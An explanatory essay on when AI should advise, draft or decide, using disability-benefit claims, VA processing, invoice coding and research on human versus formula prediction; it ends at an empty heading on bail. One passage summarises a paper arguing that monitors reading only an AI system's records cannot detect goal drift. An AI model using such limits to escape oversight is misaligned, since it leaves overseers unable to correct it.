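# Human oversight versus automation of judgment in AI deployment decisions

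## What has to be decided when an AI system is put to work

Organisations that use AI to make decisions have to settle how much of each decision to leave to the software and how much to a person. Some use AI only for advice, some have it draft work that an employee approves, and some let it decide without anyone reviewing the individual case. The dispute over which to choose, and when, is about accuracy, cost and who answers for mistakes.

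A claim for a disability benefit raises most of the issues in dispute. The US Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million of these claims a year, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) from the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI and disability benefits. Suppose one comes from a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine and depression. Under the agency's regulation, *Evaluation of Disability*, an examiner asks up to five questions in a fixed order and stops as soon as one settles the claim. Is she already earning a substantial wage? Does she have a severe impairment that has lasted, or will last, at least twelve months? Does it match or equal an entry in the agency's list of disabling conditions? If it doesn't, can she still do her old job? If she can't, could she adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience? Before asking about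 her old job, the examiner has to assess her "residual functional capacity", the most she can still do in a work setting despite her limitations.

### Five arrangements

An agency could handle this claim in at least five ways.

1. A person decides alone. A state examiner reads the file, which can run to more than 1,000 pages, works through the questions and writes the decision.
2. AI advises. Software sorts the file, points to the passages that matter or estimates the chance that the claim qualifies, and the examiner decides. Some state examiners already work this way with a tool named IMAGEN, which organises medical records and brings out the key evidence. Advice can also come late in the process: Social Security's Insight software searches judges' draft opinions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.
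3. AI drafts and a person signs. The software writes the decision with its reasons, and the examiner, now a reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects it. Sign-off means approval by a named person, who answers for the output, before it takes effect. A modest real case comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a separate disability scheme for former members of the armed forces. There AI fills out the memos on toxic exposure that certain claims need, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*.
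4. AI decides and passes on the hard cases, which is also known as selective automation. The software might grant the claims it rates as near-certain and send the warehouse worker's to an examiner.
5. AI decides alone. Under this full automation every decision takes effect without anyone reviewing the case, and auditors check a sample afterwards. Some US states have used algorithms with little or no human involvement to allot home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

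A small change in permissions can move a system from one arrangement to another. Social Security's Quick Disability Determination model predicts which claims are very likely to succeed, and the agency speeds up their review. If the agency also let the model grant those claims, AI advice would become selective automation without any new code. The agency reports in *Super intelligence at Social Security* that it has used such advisory systems for more than 20 years ("super intelligence" is its current name for AI).

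### Structured steps, predictions and judgments

The examiner's work on the claim involves more than one kind of task. Checking the claimant's earnings is a structured task, meaning that its inputs, constraints and form of output are definite enough for someone to check the result against them. The examiner determines whether her pay is above a threshold, which in 2026 is $1,690 a month, or $2,830 for blind claimants, according to the agency's slides in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026).

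Deciding whether her impairment will last twelve months requires predicting a fact. Nobody knows the answer on the day of the decision, but anyone can check it a year later.

Assessing residual functional capacity depends much more on judgment, which means weighing aims, exceptions and context where no agreed procedure settles the answer. Part of it is factual, such as how much the claimant can lift. But the examiner must also answer two questions that more data would help with but not resolve: how far to credit her account of pain that the scans only partly explain, and what to infer from a two-year gap in her records if she had no health insurance in those years.

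Developers can make a judgment look like a prediction by changing the model's target. A model trained on past decisions estimates what an examiner or a judge would decide, and it may do so very well, but those decision-makers disagreed with each other. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that for many years individual Social Security judges granted anywhere from 10% to 90% of claims, though the agency has since made them more consistent. A model that reproduced this record perfectly would predict what the agency usually does, but not what it ought to do in the warehouse worker's case.

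Steps also differ in verifiability, or how quickly and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right. A pay record settles the earnings question in seconds. A summary of a 1,000-page file is harder to verify. A reviewer can check each line against the page it came from, but can find omissions only by reading the whole file, and then the summary has saved no time. No record contains the right answer for residual functional capacity. The closest available check is an appeal, and the Academy estimates that 48% of the initial denials that claimants appeal end in an award. This figure is an imperfect measure of error because health can worsen and new evidence can arrive in the meantime, and claimants who give up are not counted.

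Different steps of the same job suit different arrangements, so whether to "automate disability claims" is too broad a question for an agency to ask. The harm a mistake can do also varies by step, and it doesn't depend on how difficult the step is. A mistake about earnings, the easiest of the five questions, can end the claim. By contrast, nobody loses a claim for failing to match the list of disabling conditions, which the agency's slides describe as a "screen in" step. Software allowed only to grant claims at that step might pay someone who does not qualify, but it could not turn away someone who does. But the Academy warns that when a tool marks only the evidence in favour of a claim, an examiner may treat the absence of marks as a reason to refuse it.

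VA uses software to prepare claims and leaves the decisions to people. Its Automated Decision Support system sorts through federal records and the evidence in a veteran's file, then compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor who decides the rating, according to The War Horse, a news outlet on military affairs. The software is used where the delay is, in evidence gathering. In July 2026, 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were in that phase, according to FedScoop, and a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every claim.

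Two recent frameworks sort tasks in nearly the same way but disagree about work like the earnings check. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the business research centre MIT CISR, rates decisions by ambiguity (how clearly data determine the answer) and risk (what a wrong answer costs). Where ambiguity is low and risk is high, it would let AI act within firm limits while people monitor it and handle the exceptions. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) rates tasks by risk and complexity. For simple but dangerous work such as dispensing medication, it calls for stringent human oversight even under partial automation. The briefing draws on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, and the paper draws on earlier studies of people working with AI. Neither kind of evidence can show which policy would lead to fewer bad outcomes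 on the same decisions.

Afroogh and colleagues also separate three powers that people often merge when they talk about a "human in the loop": starting a task, controlling how it proceeds, and having final authority. An examiner may keep final authority over the warehouse worker's claim while software determines which of her 1,000 pages the examiner reads.

Grading automation by level long predates current AI. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it acts if the operator approves or, one level up, unless the operator objects within a limited time. At the top, it acts and ignores the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split this single scale into four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an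 action and carrying it out. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. VA's summary tool is high on gathering and near the bottom on choosing. The five arrangements are roughly a coarse version of the scale for choosing, with a route for hard cases and an audit added. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as taking over part of it, so an examiner with a summary tool has a different job from one without. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models of this type may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, so it is safer to use the levels to describe a system than to predict how its operators will behave.

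### What counts as success

People who report that an AI deployment "worked" may be using any of several standards, two of which concern accuracy. Suppose examiners alone get 80 claims in 100 right, software alone gets 90, and examiners using the software get 86. The deployment improves on the examiners alone, which researchers call augmentation, but the agency would make four fewer mistakes per hundred claims by using only the software. Synergy, which means beating the better of the two, would require a score above 90. A report that gives only the gain from 80 to 86 is true but omits the software's score of 90, the number that matters most to anyone choosing between human sign-off and full automation.

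Cost and speed also matter, since delay harms people who cannot work. The average wait for a first decision at Social Security grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024. The agency has since reported a 30% cut in its backlog, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

Another consideration is the harm from the worst errors, which average accuracy does not show. A system that decides 90 of 100 claims correctly may still be the worse choice if all ten mistakes deny claims from people with no other income.

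The remaining criterion is whether someone can explain the result to the person it affects and answer for it. Having a person sign off on each case is one way to arrange this, but there are others. One NZ, a telecommunications company in the MIT CISR interviews, requires every AI agent it deploys to have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. The owner answers for the system as a whole and doesn't need to see individual cases.

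VA's claims system shows how one deployment can have different results on each comparison. The program paid over $195 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to a VA figure cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, according to a statement quoted by Government Executive (2026), though these figures do not show how much of the fall came from the software. VA officials say that accuracy also rose, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. If so, the system does better than a person alone. Whether it does better than the better of person and AI is unknown, because VA does not let the software decide claims by itself.

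A VA employee is formally responsible for each decision, but whether that employee can catch a bad summary depends on time and training, and the record on both is less reassuring. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026) recalls earlier findings of gaps in how VA manages claims processors' training and oversees the quality of contractors' medical exams. Jason Anderson, a former VA claims rater, told The War Horse that doing the work both fast and well is really hard. An 81-day average does not rule out the worst errors, in which the decisive records of a small group of veterans never reached the summary sheet.

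Social Security's fast track gives some claimants quicker decisions, and this need not hurt anyone else, since everybody who meets the criteria is entitled to the benefit. But the fast-tracked cases are mostly cancer, and a review by the consultancy Abt Associates found Black and Hispanic people under-represented among the fast-tracked claimants. The review did not establish whether the model is biased. The National Academy of Social Insurance wants the staff time saved by automation to go to the claims that software handles badly. Otherwise, the tool could pass a test of average speed while the hardest claims take as long as before.

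### The sign-off rule and its rivals

A common proposal for choosing among the arrangements is the sign-off rule, which permits AI where the task is structured and a named person reviews and approves the output, but not where it would replace human judgment. Under this rule, software could compare the warehouse worker's pay with the threshold, index her file and draft the letter, with an examiner approving each, but the examiner alone would assess her residual functional capacity. Most of the hard cases meet only one of the rule's two conditions, a structured task and a human reviewer. An automatic earnings check that nobody signs is structured but unreviewed. If AI drafts a capacity assessment and an examiner approves it, there is a reviewer, but the software made the initial judgment. The National Academy of Social Insurance takes a similar position but is less strict about routine work.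 It accepts that an agency could automate certain administrative processes, but holds that fully automating benefit decisions would jeopardise claimants' rights.

People who reject the rule or doubt that it works hold three rival views. Some think the more accurate decision-maker should decide, whether that is the person or the software, and that a human signature harms the claimant if it lowers accuracy. Others think human sign-off often gives false assurance, because reviewers under pressure approve errors they had the evidence to catch. A third group thinks certain decisions should stay with people however accurate the software becomes, and several legal systems have partly written this view into law.

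## The case for AI on structured work with a person signing off

The strongest case for the sign-off rule rests on three premises. A structured task makes the AI's errors visible, so a person can catch them easily. The reviewer has information about the case that the system lacks. And a signature makes someone responsible whom a claimant, a manager or a court can question and penalise. All three are plausible, but each depends on conditions that the rule does not specify.

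### What the premises require

Structure helps a reviewer only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku quickly, however long it took to solve, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Adding two 900-digit numbers is also highly structured, but checking the sum takes roughly as long as doing the addition again. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. An organisation can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or test cases, but it has to pay for that preparation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a task as ready for automation only when a person can verify the output affordably.

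The reviewer also needs access to whatever the answer must be checked against. References in scientific papers follow a rigid format, but an invented one looks exactly like a real one. An audit cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. Readers can find those errors only by searching the literature. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), errors in some knowledge work may stay hidden from everyone but experts even after the output is in use.

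*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI accountants, illustrates the premise about context. The model Muse-Spark-1.1 had to reconcile a ledger of costs advanced for clients. It found a labelling mistake worth $2,950 but missed $23,500 of attorney fees in the wrong account. It never opened the addendum that settled how to treat those fees, and it took the zero balance in the correct account as a sign that nothing belonged there.

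An accountant who knew the client might have asked why that account was empty, but one who reviewed only the finished reconciliation would have seen totals that agreed. A human reviewer therefore helps only if they have access to the missing context and look for it, and neither is guaranteed. The human's advantage may also be temporary, since a more thorough model would have opened the addendum.

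The reviewer's experience seems to matter. A study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, which Murray (2025) describes in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, found that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its answers, even those it had flagged as uncertain. Accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

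Of the premises, responsibility depends least on catching errors. Even if the examiner who signs the warehouse worker's decision finds nothing to correct, the worker has someone to ask about it. This is useful only if the examiner can explain and defend the decision. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) applies this test to scientific peer review and argues that knowing a reviewer used AI does not show whether the reviewer understood the verdict and could defend it. Li and colleagues add that whoever signs needs the evidence, the time and the power to act. The signer must also face a real possibility of a penalty, or signing gives them no reason to take care.

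However, an institution can be held responsible for an AI's output even if nobody signed off on it. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held Air Canada responsible, even though no employee had approved the message. When a person does sign off, that person is responsible along with the institution.

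### The HAIF matrix

The most explicit published criteria come from Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that share their work with AI (the letters stand for Human–AI Integration Framework). A team gives each task four ratings:

- Structuredness: how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are (Low, Medium or High).
- Verifiability: Low if checking takes deep expertise or is subjective, Medium if it takes some effort, High if it is objective and a program could do it.
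- Consequence of error: Low if the error is internal and correctable, Medium if it is external with a moderate cost, High if it is legal, financial, reputational or a matter of safety.
- Demonstrated capability: the AI's observed quality on this specific type of task (Unproven, Emerging, Established or Mature).

The ratings lead to one of five arrangements. "AI-restricted" means the team bans AI from the task. At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI's help. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, the output goes out, automated checks run, and people inspect a sample, which Bara would start at 20%. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, while people handle exceptions and audit periodically.

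| Structuredness, verifiability and capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, High, Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, High, Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, Medium, Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, Medium, Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, Medium, Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
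| Structuredness or verifiability Low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Capability Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

Tier 2 is the arrangement that the sign-off rule prescribes. When errors would be serious, Bara is stricter than the rule and allows Tier 2 only if structure and verifiability are both High and the AI has at least an Established record. When errors would be minor, Bara is more permissive, and a good record is enough that every output no longer has to be reviewed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also bases delegation on verifiability, allowing highly verifiable tasks such as mathematical proofs to go even to an agent that nobody trusts.

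Every output has a named human owner at every tier, but the owner doesn't have to review each one. At the higher tiers, the owner may only confirm that the monitoring worked. Bara keeps the premise about responsibility and insists on a person because, when accountability belongs to a process, nobody has enough incentive to keep up the quality of the checks.

An AI system that has never done a task starts as Unproven, however capable it is in general, and its rating can rise only on evidence from lower tiers. Bara recommends at least three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3 before each promotion, with an error rate below a set limit and no critical errors. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's example, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. A system is demoted immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger the demotion. This caution has some support,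 since tests before deployment often fail to predict how AI performs at work, according to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). But if a new model counts as a new system, the process starts again with every upgrade.

The evidence rule also provides no way to lift some bans. When an AI is Unproven and its errors would do serious harm, the matrix bans it without offering a pilot to gather the missing evidence. An agency could gather that evidence by running the software on closed files, where its output affects nobody, but Bara doesn't propose this.

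Tier 2 also takes considerable human effort. Bara estimates that review takes 30% to 60% of the effort a person originally needed to do the work, and that specifying the task takes another 15% to 30%. If both ranges are percentages of that original effort, AI saves between 10% and 55% of it.

### Coding an invoice and ending a benefit

A property company might receive 100,000 invoices a year. According to *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an article from Northeastern University's computer science college, the company has to assign each one a vendor code, a property code and one or more accounts in its general ledger, the master record of its finances.

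A finance director could rate invoice coding High for structure, because every answer comes from a fixed list, and High for verifiability. Consequence looks Low, because an accountant can correct a wrong code the next month. After a good year, the AI's record is Mature. These ratings put the work in Tier 4, where nobody looks at an ordinary invoice.

An auditor could rate the same work only Medium for structure and verifiability. *Inside the Noise* (2026), from the same college, describes several invoices bundled into one document, missing contract terms, unclear late-fee policies and difficulty measuring the AI's accuracy at all. The auditor could also rate the consequence High, because *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) points out that ledger codes feed into tax returns and businesses risk penalties for mistakes. With an Established record, these ratings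 give Tier 1, where a person codes every invoice with AI's help.

Even if the two disagreed only about the consequence, the answer would move from Tier 4 to Tier 2, from almost no review to review of every invoice. Bara's definitions don't resolve the disagreement, because a wrong ledger code is both an internal, correctable error and a financial one. The matrix also assigns a single tier to each type of task, whereas *Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends letting AI handle routine invoices and sending complex ones to experts.

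Now suppose Social Security has been paying the warehouse worker a benefit and is considering whether to stop. If the reason is that her pay has risen above the threshold, structure, verifiability and consequence are all High. With an Established or Mature record, the matrix gives Tier 2, and an examiner reviews and signs, as the sign-off rule would require.

If the ground is that her back has improved enough for her to work, structure or verifiability is probably Low and the matrix bans AI. Read literally, the ban would cover a tool that only sorts her medical file. The agency could avoid that by rating file-sorting separately, so whether AI is allowed depends partly on how the agency divides up the work, and Bara gives no rule for that.

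The consequence rating is contestable here too. An official could argue that the harm is moderate, and the rating Medium, because an appeal can restore a benefit stopped by mistake. With a Mature record, the earnings check would then fall under Tier 3. Software would stop people's payments, and a person would review perhaps one case in five. But a claimant with no other income could lose her home before her appeal is heard. Bara doesn't specify whose loss counts, and the answer here determines whether anyone reviews her file.

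Bara's worked example, an invented software team, does not follow the table closely. The team assigns Tier 1 to a script that changes live customer data, although the task is rated High for consequence and the AI's capability is only Emerging. Under the table's only row for Emerging capability, AI would not be allowed to do such a task. The table is also incomplete. Leaving aside Low and Unproven ratings, it lists five of the twelve possible combinations of structuredness, verifiability and capability.

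### Where the other frameworks disagree

For clear-cut decisions where errors have serious consequences, Bara agrees with Afroogh and colleagues that human oversight should be strict, while MIT CISR would let AI act within limits. One NZ, the telecommunications company in MIT CISR's interviews, treats financial reconciliation as such a decision and makes its chief financial officer the AI agent's owner. The same category would include invoice coding and, if read literally, stopping the warehouse worker's benefit because of her earnings.

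MIT CISR argues that having a person reply to every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving the results. That argument is reasonable for a phone plan, where the customer can complain the next day and the company can reverse the mistake, but it is much weaker when a mistake leaves someone without income before it is fixed.

For costly decisions that are also ambiguous, these sources all want a person in charge, but they disagree about whether AI should have any part. Bara rules it out. MIT CISR wants executives to lead and AI to supply analysis and options. Afroogh and colleagues give AI an "adversarial" role, in which it argues against the person's decision to expose blind spots. They hold that no task justifies leaving AI out completely, yet, drawing on earlier work on patient care, they advise against any use of AI for intermediate-risk patients whose condition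 is most uncertain. They also consider the wishes of the people affected, since a patient may want a nurse even where software is just as accurate.

A protocol from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab starts from what an organisation loses when it removes the person. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, put each role through five gates in order:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, or the person keeps the role.
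2. The risk of losing tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced staff, must score below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the person keeps the role.
3. The loss of resilience when systems fail must score below 0.70, or the person keeps the role.
4. Exposure to regulation must score below 0.70, or the AI does the work under human supervision.
5. The loss of trust among customers and staff must score below 0.70, or the AI assists and a person decides.

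A role that passes every gate still goes to human supervision unless the weighted average of its four risk scores is below 0.60. Invoice entry passes easily, with a 50% saving, risk scores of 0.00, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.13, and a weighted average of 0.10, so the protocol automates it from end to end. Triage of technical breakdowns stays with a person because it scores 0.82 for lost resilience. In the example, it has no manual fallback and five other systems depend on it.

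None of the gates tests how often the AI is right or whether anyone could tell. The first gate measures cost savings by default, though it can account for accuracy if the organisation puts a monetary value on it. A supervised task at the expensive end of Bara's estimate, with a saving of 10%, would fail that gate, and the person would go on doing the work without AI.

The protocol adds a reason for human involvement that the three premises miss. Several steps may each be safe to automate, but automating all of them may leave a process that nobody can run by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore issue a warning when automated steps take up 80% or more of a process's working time. A human step cancels the warning only if a regulator requires that step, so a reviewer the company employs by choice doesn't count, however good the review. This is odd if the concern is whether anyone could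 take over.

### How far anyone has tested the criteria

None of the four publications reports a test of its criteria against outcomes.

| Framework | Where the criteria come from | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bara | Argument from research on automation, quality control and project management | An invented example; field studies are future work |
| MIT CISR | Interviews with 27 executives | No comparison of outcomes; One NZ supplies examples |
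| Afroogh and colleagues | Other researchers' experiments and surveys | Validation is future work |
| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Consensus among staff of one lab | Invented role profiles; a study of past decisions is under way, without results so far |

Afroogh and colleagues draw most closely on evidence, but the experiments they cite tested particular ways of combining people and AI, and no one in them used the matrix to choose one. One NZ reports that AI agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in its app and that another agent cut the time needed to define a marketing audience by 60%. These figures measure volume and speed, not how many answers were right.

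The Santander team tested its protocol's sensitivity and found that raising the deciding threshold by 14% did not change the answer in any of its four examples. This is reassuring about the thresholds but provides little evidence that the scores are reliable. Some scores depend on 1-to-5 ratings of things like expert judgment and team morale, and the team has not yet measured whether two analysts would give the same ratings. The invoice example suggests they might not. The protocol's profile of invoice entry assumes the job needs no expert judgment, whereas *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* describes assigning ledger codes as nuanced work that takes specialised skills.

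The nearest thing to outcome evidence comes from Choi and Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The accountants mostly use AI for routine bookkeeping and remain responsible for the result. Murray reports that accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, and that firms using it kept records 12% more detailed. This supports the optimism about structured work behind the sign-off rule, at least when AI assists people rather than replacing them. But accountants who take up AI may differ from those who don't, and a more detailed ledger can still contain wrong codes. The figures also include no comparison with AI working alone, so they can't show whether the accountants' review was worthwhile.

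### Whether the human anchor has to be a reviewer

Li and colleagues seem to offer a stronger argument for the sign-off rule. They argue that any AI system that serves human purposes structurally requires human judgment. They use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter the system.

Their main proof concerns drift, where a system comes to pursue something other than its authorised goal. If two runs leave identical records but the system departed from its goal in just one, a monitor that reads only the records must give both runs the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. More monitors reading the same records would not help. Their everyday example is an invented reference, because nothing in the paper that cites it can reveal whether the cited work exists.

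A literature search can supply information from outside the record, and a program can run that search. The proof therefore shows that some information must come from outside the record, but leaves open who or what supplies it. Li and colleagues present a second result, based on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. They show that no general method can certify in advance that any given system will keep its goal forever. This is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs, but software could do that checking too.

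They also work out how far apart the checks can be. If each step of a task is right with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the steps are 95% reliable and the target is at least even odds that all are right, checks can be at most 13 steps apart, since 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49. At 99% reliability the limit is 68 steps, and it grows without bound as reliability approaches 100%. If the target is 90%, steps that are 95% reliable need a check after every two. This holds whether a person or a program does the checking.

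Li and colleagues' conclusion that people and institutions keep authority over goals follows from their definitions, without any of the proofs. They consider only AI that serves human purposes, and they define a system's goal as the standard set by its "principal", the person or institution with authority over it. Execution, checking and routine decisions can all go to machines.

They apply the same reasoning to particular tasks. Where a program can fully verify the work, as in reconciling settlements, they would have people review the specification and check almost nothing during operation. For medical sign-off and judicial decisions, they call for a final human signature where the governing rules require an answerable person, but they don't separately argue that those rules are right. It seems they would accept One NZ's arrangement for most work, since a named owner answers for an AI agent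 there without seeing each case.

The argument applies to individual cases only where the authorised standard leaves open the point that decides the case. For example, no rule settles how much an examiner should believe the warehouse worker's account of her pain. Whoever decides that is partly setting the standard, so if only people may set standards, a person has to decide. But the agency could settle the point once, as a policy, and let software apply it to her and everyone in her position.

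## The case for letting the more accurate decision-maker decide

Software that applies one policy to everyone gives two claimants with identical files the same answer. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that such consistency is often enough to beat experts at prediction. Their findings support the first rival to the sign-off rule, the view that the more accurate decision-maker should decide. In the earlier example, software alone gets 90 claims in 100 right and examiners using it get 86, so on this view the software should decide alone.

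### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of human and mechanical prediction back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess noted 21 facts about each, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share undecided.

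In 1943 the psychologist Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

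Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines it. After a correction to one study, the procedure had done at least as well as the experts in all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies, on matters from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy. The procedure was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the procedure. The full analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the procedures were about 10% more accurate on average.

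Grove and Meehl would count ties as wins for the formula, because a formula usually costs less. But an agency that wants someone to answer for each decision could just as reasonably count them as wins for the person. So the record is much stronger evidence that experts rarely beat formulas than that they usually lose to them.

### Why a simple sum can beat the people who chose its ingredients

The winning formulas were often crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test on psychology students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers rated them some years after admission. The admissions committee's scores correlated 0.19 with those later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college, each put on a common scale, correlated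 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, repeated the exercise on several sets of data, comparing the judges with three formulas. The first imitated the judges by estimating how much weight each one gave to each piece of evidence. The second used random weights, fixing only whether each piece of evidence counted for or against, and the third used equal weights.

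| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

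An imitation of a judge can beat the judge because it applies the same policy without the judge's lapses. People apply their own policies unevenly because they are tired, or because the last file affects how they read the next one. If those lapses are unrelated to the outcome, a judge's accuracy equals the accuracy of their policy multiplied by the correlation between their judgments and that policy. For the Illinois students, a correlation of 0.66 would explain the whole gap, since 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33.

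The random weights did about as well as the imitation of the judges, so the experts contributed only their knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors described features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

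Dawes would therefore have experts choose and record the evidence, but not do the final weighing. This is nearly the reverse of the sign-off rule. The philosophers Bishop and Trout say more bluntly that experts making high-stakes judgments should sometimes hand their whole caseload to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known exception. Suppose a formula with a good record gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. You should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data.

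Similarly, software might predict that the warehouse worker's back will recover within a year, while the examiner has just learned that she had a severe stroke last week. The stroke is easy to confirm and almost settles the question. An examiner's impression that she "doesn't seem that ill" is neither easy to confirm nor close to conclusive, although it may feel just as decisive.

On a yes-or-no decision, overriding the software helps only when the software is wrong. If it is right on 90 claims in 100 and an examiner overrides ten at random, the examiner can expect to correct one mistake and create nine. To break even, the examiner has to pick claims on which the software is wrong half the time, five times its usual error rate. The threshold is lower when the software's mistake would be worse than the examiner's. If wrongly refusing a claim does three times the harm of wrongly granting one,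 overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in four, so an agency could sensibly give examiners more freedom to grant than to refuse.

In practice, people make too many exceptions to a formula's answer. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could depart from it, and concluded that the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found something similar at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often. Both results are examples of under-response, which means giving correct advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

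An agency could still allow overrides, but only when they are based on facts that the software did not have and that someone else can confirm. It could then record how the overridden cases turned out. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the agency should add it to the model.

### When intuition deserves trust

Not all psychologists who study experts are this pessimistic. Gary Klein had spent years studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often very good, whereas Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on how judgment goes wrong. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agree that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is worth trusting. They hold that it is worth trusting if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what happens, and if the person has had a real chance to learn those cues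 through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks meet neither.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but still wins over time. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the conditions are linked, because people can learn accurately from experience only if the task is predictable.

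These conditions apply only partly to machines. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better than people when the environment is either weakly regular or almost perfectly regular. An algorithm can detect weak cues in a large body of data and use them consistently, and it avoids the lapses of attention that lead people to make mistakes in highly regular environments. A machine also doesn't need prompt feedback on its own decisions, since it can learn from thousands of old cases at once.

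An algorithm needs a suitable set of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. So a human expert and an algorithm can both be untrustworthy on the same task. A disability examiner seldom learns whether a rejected applicant found work, and software trained on the agency's files would lack that information too.

### Bail: what happens to people nobody released

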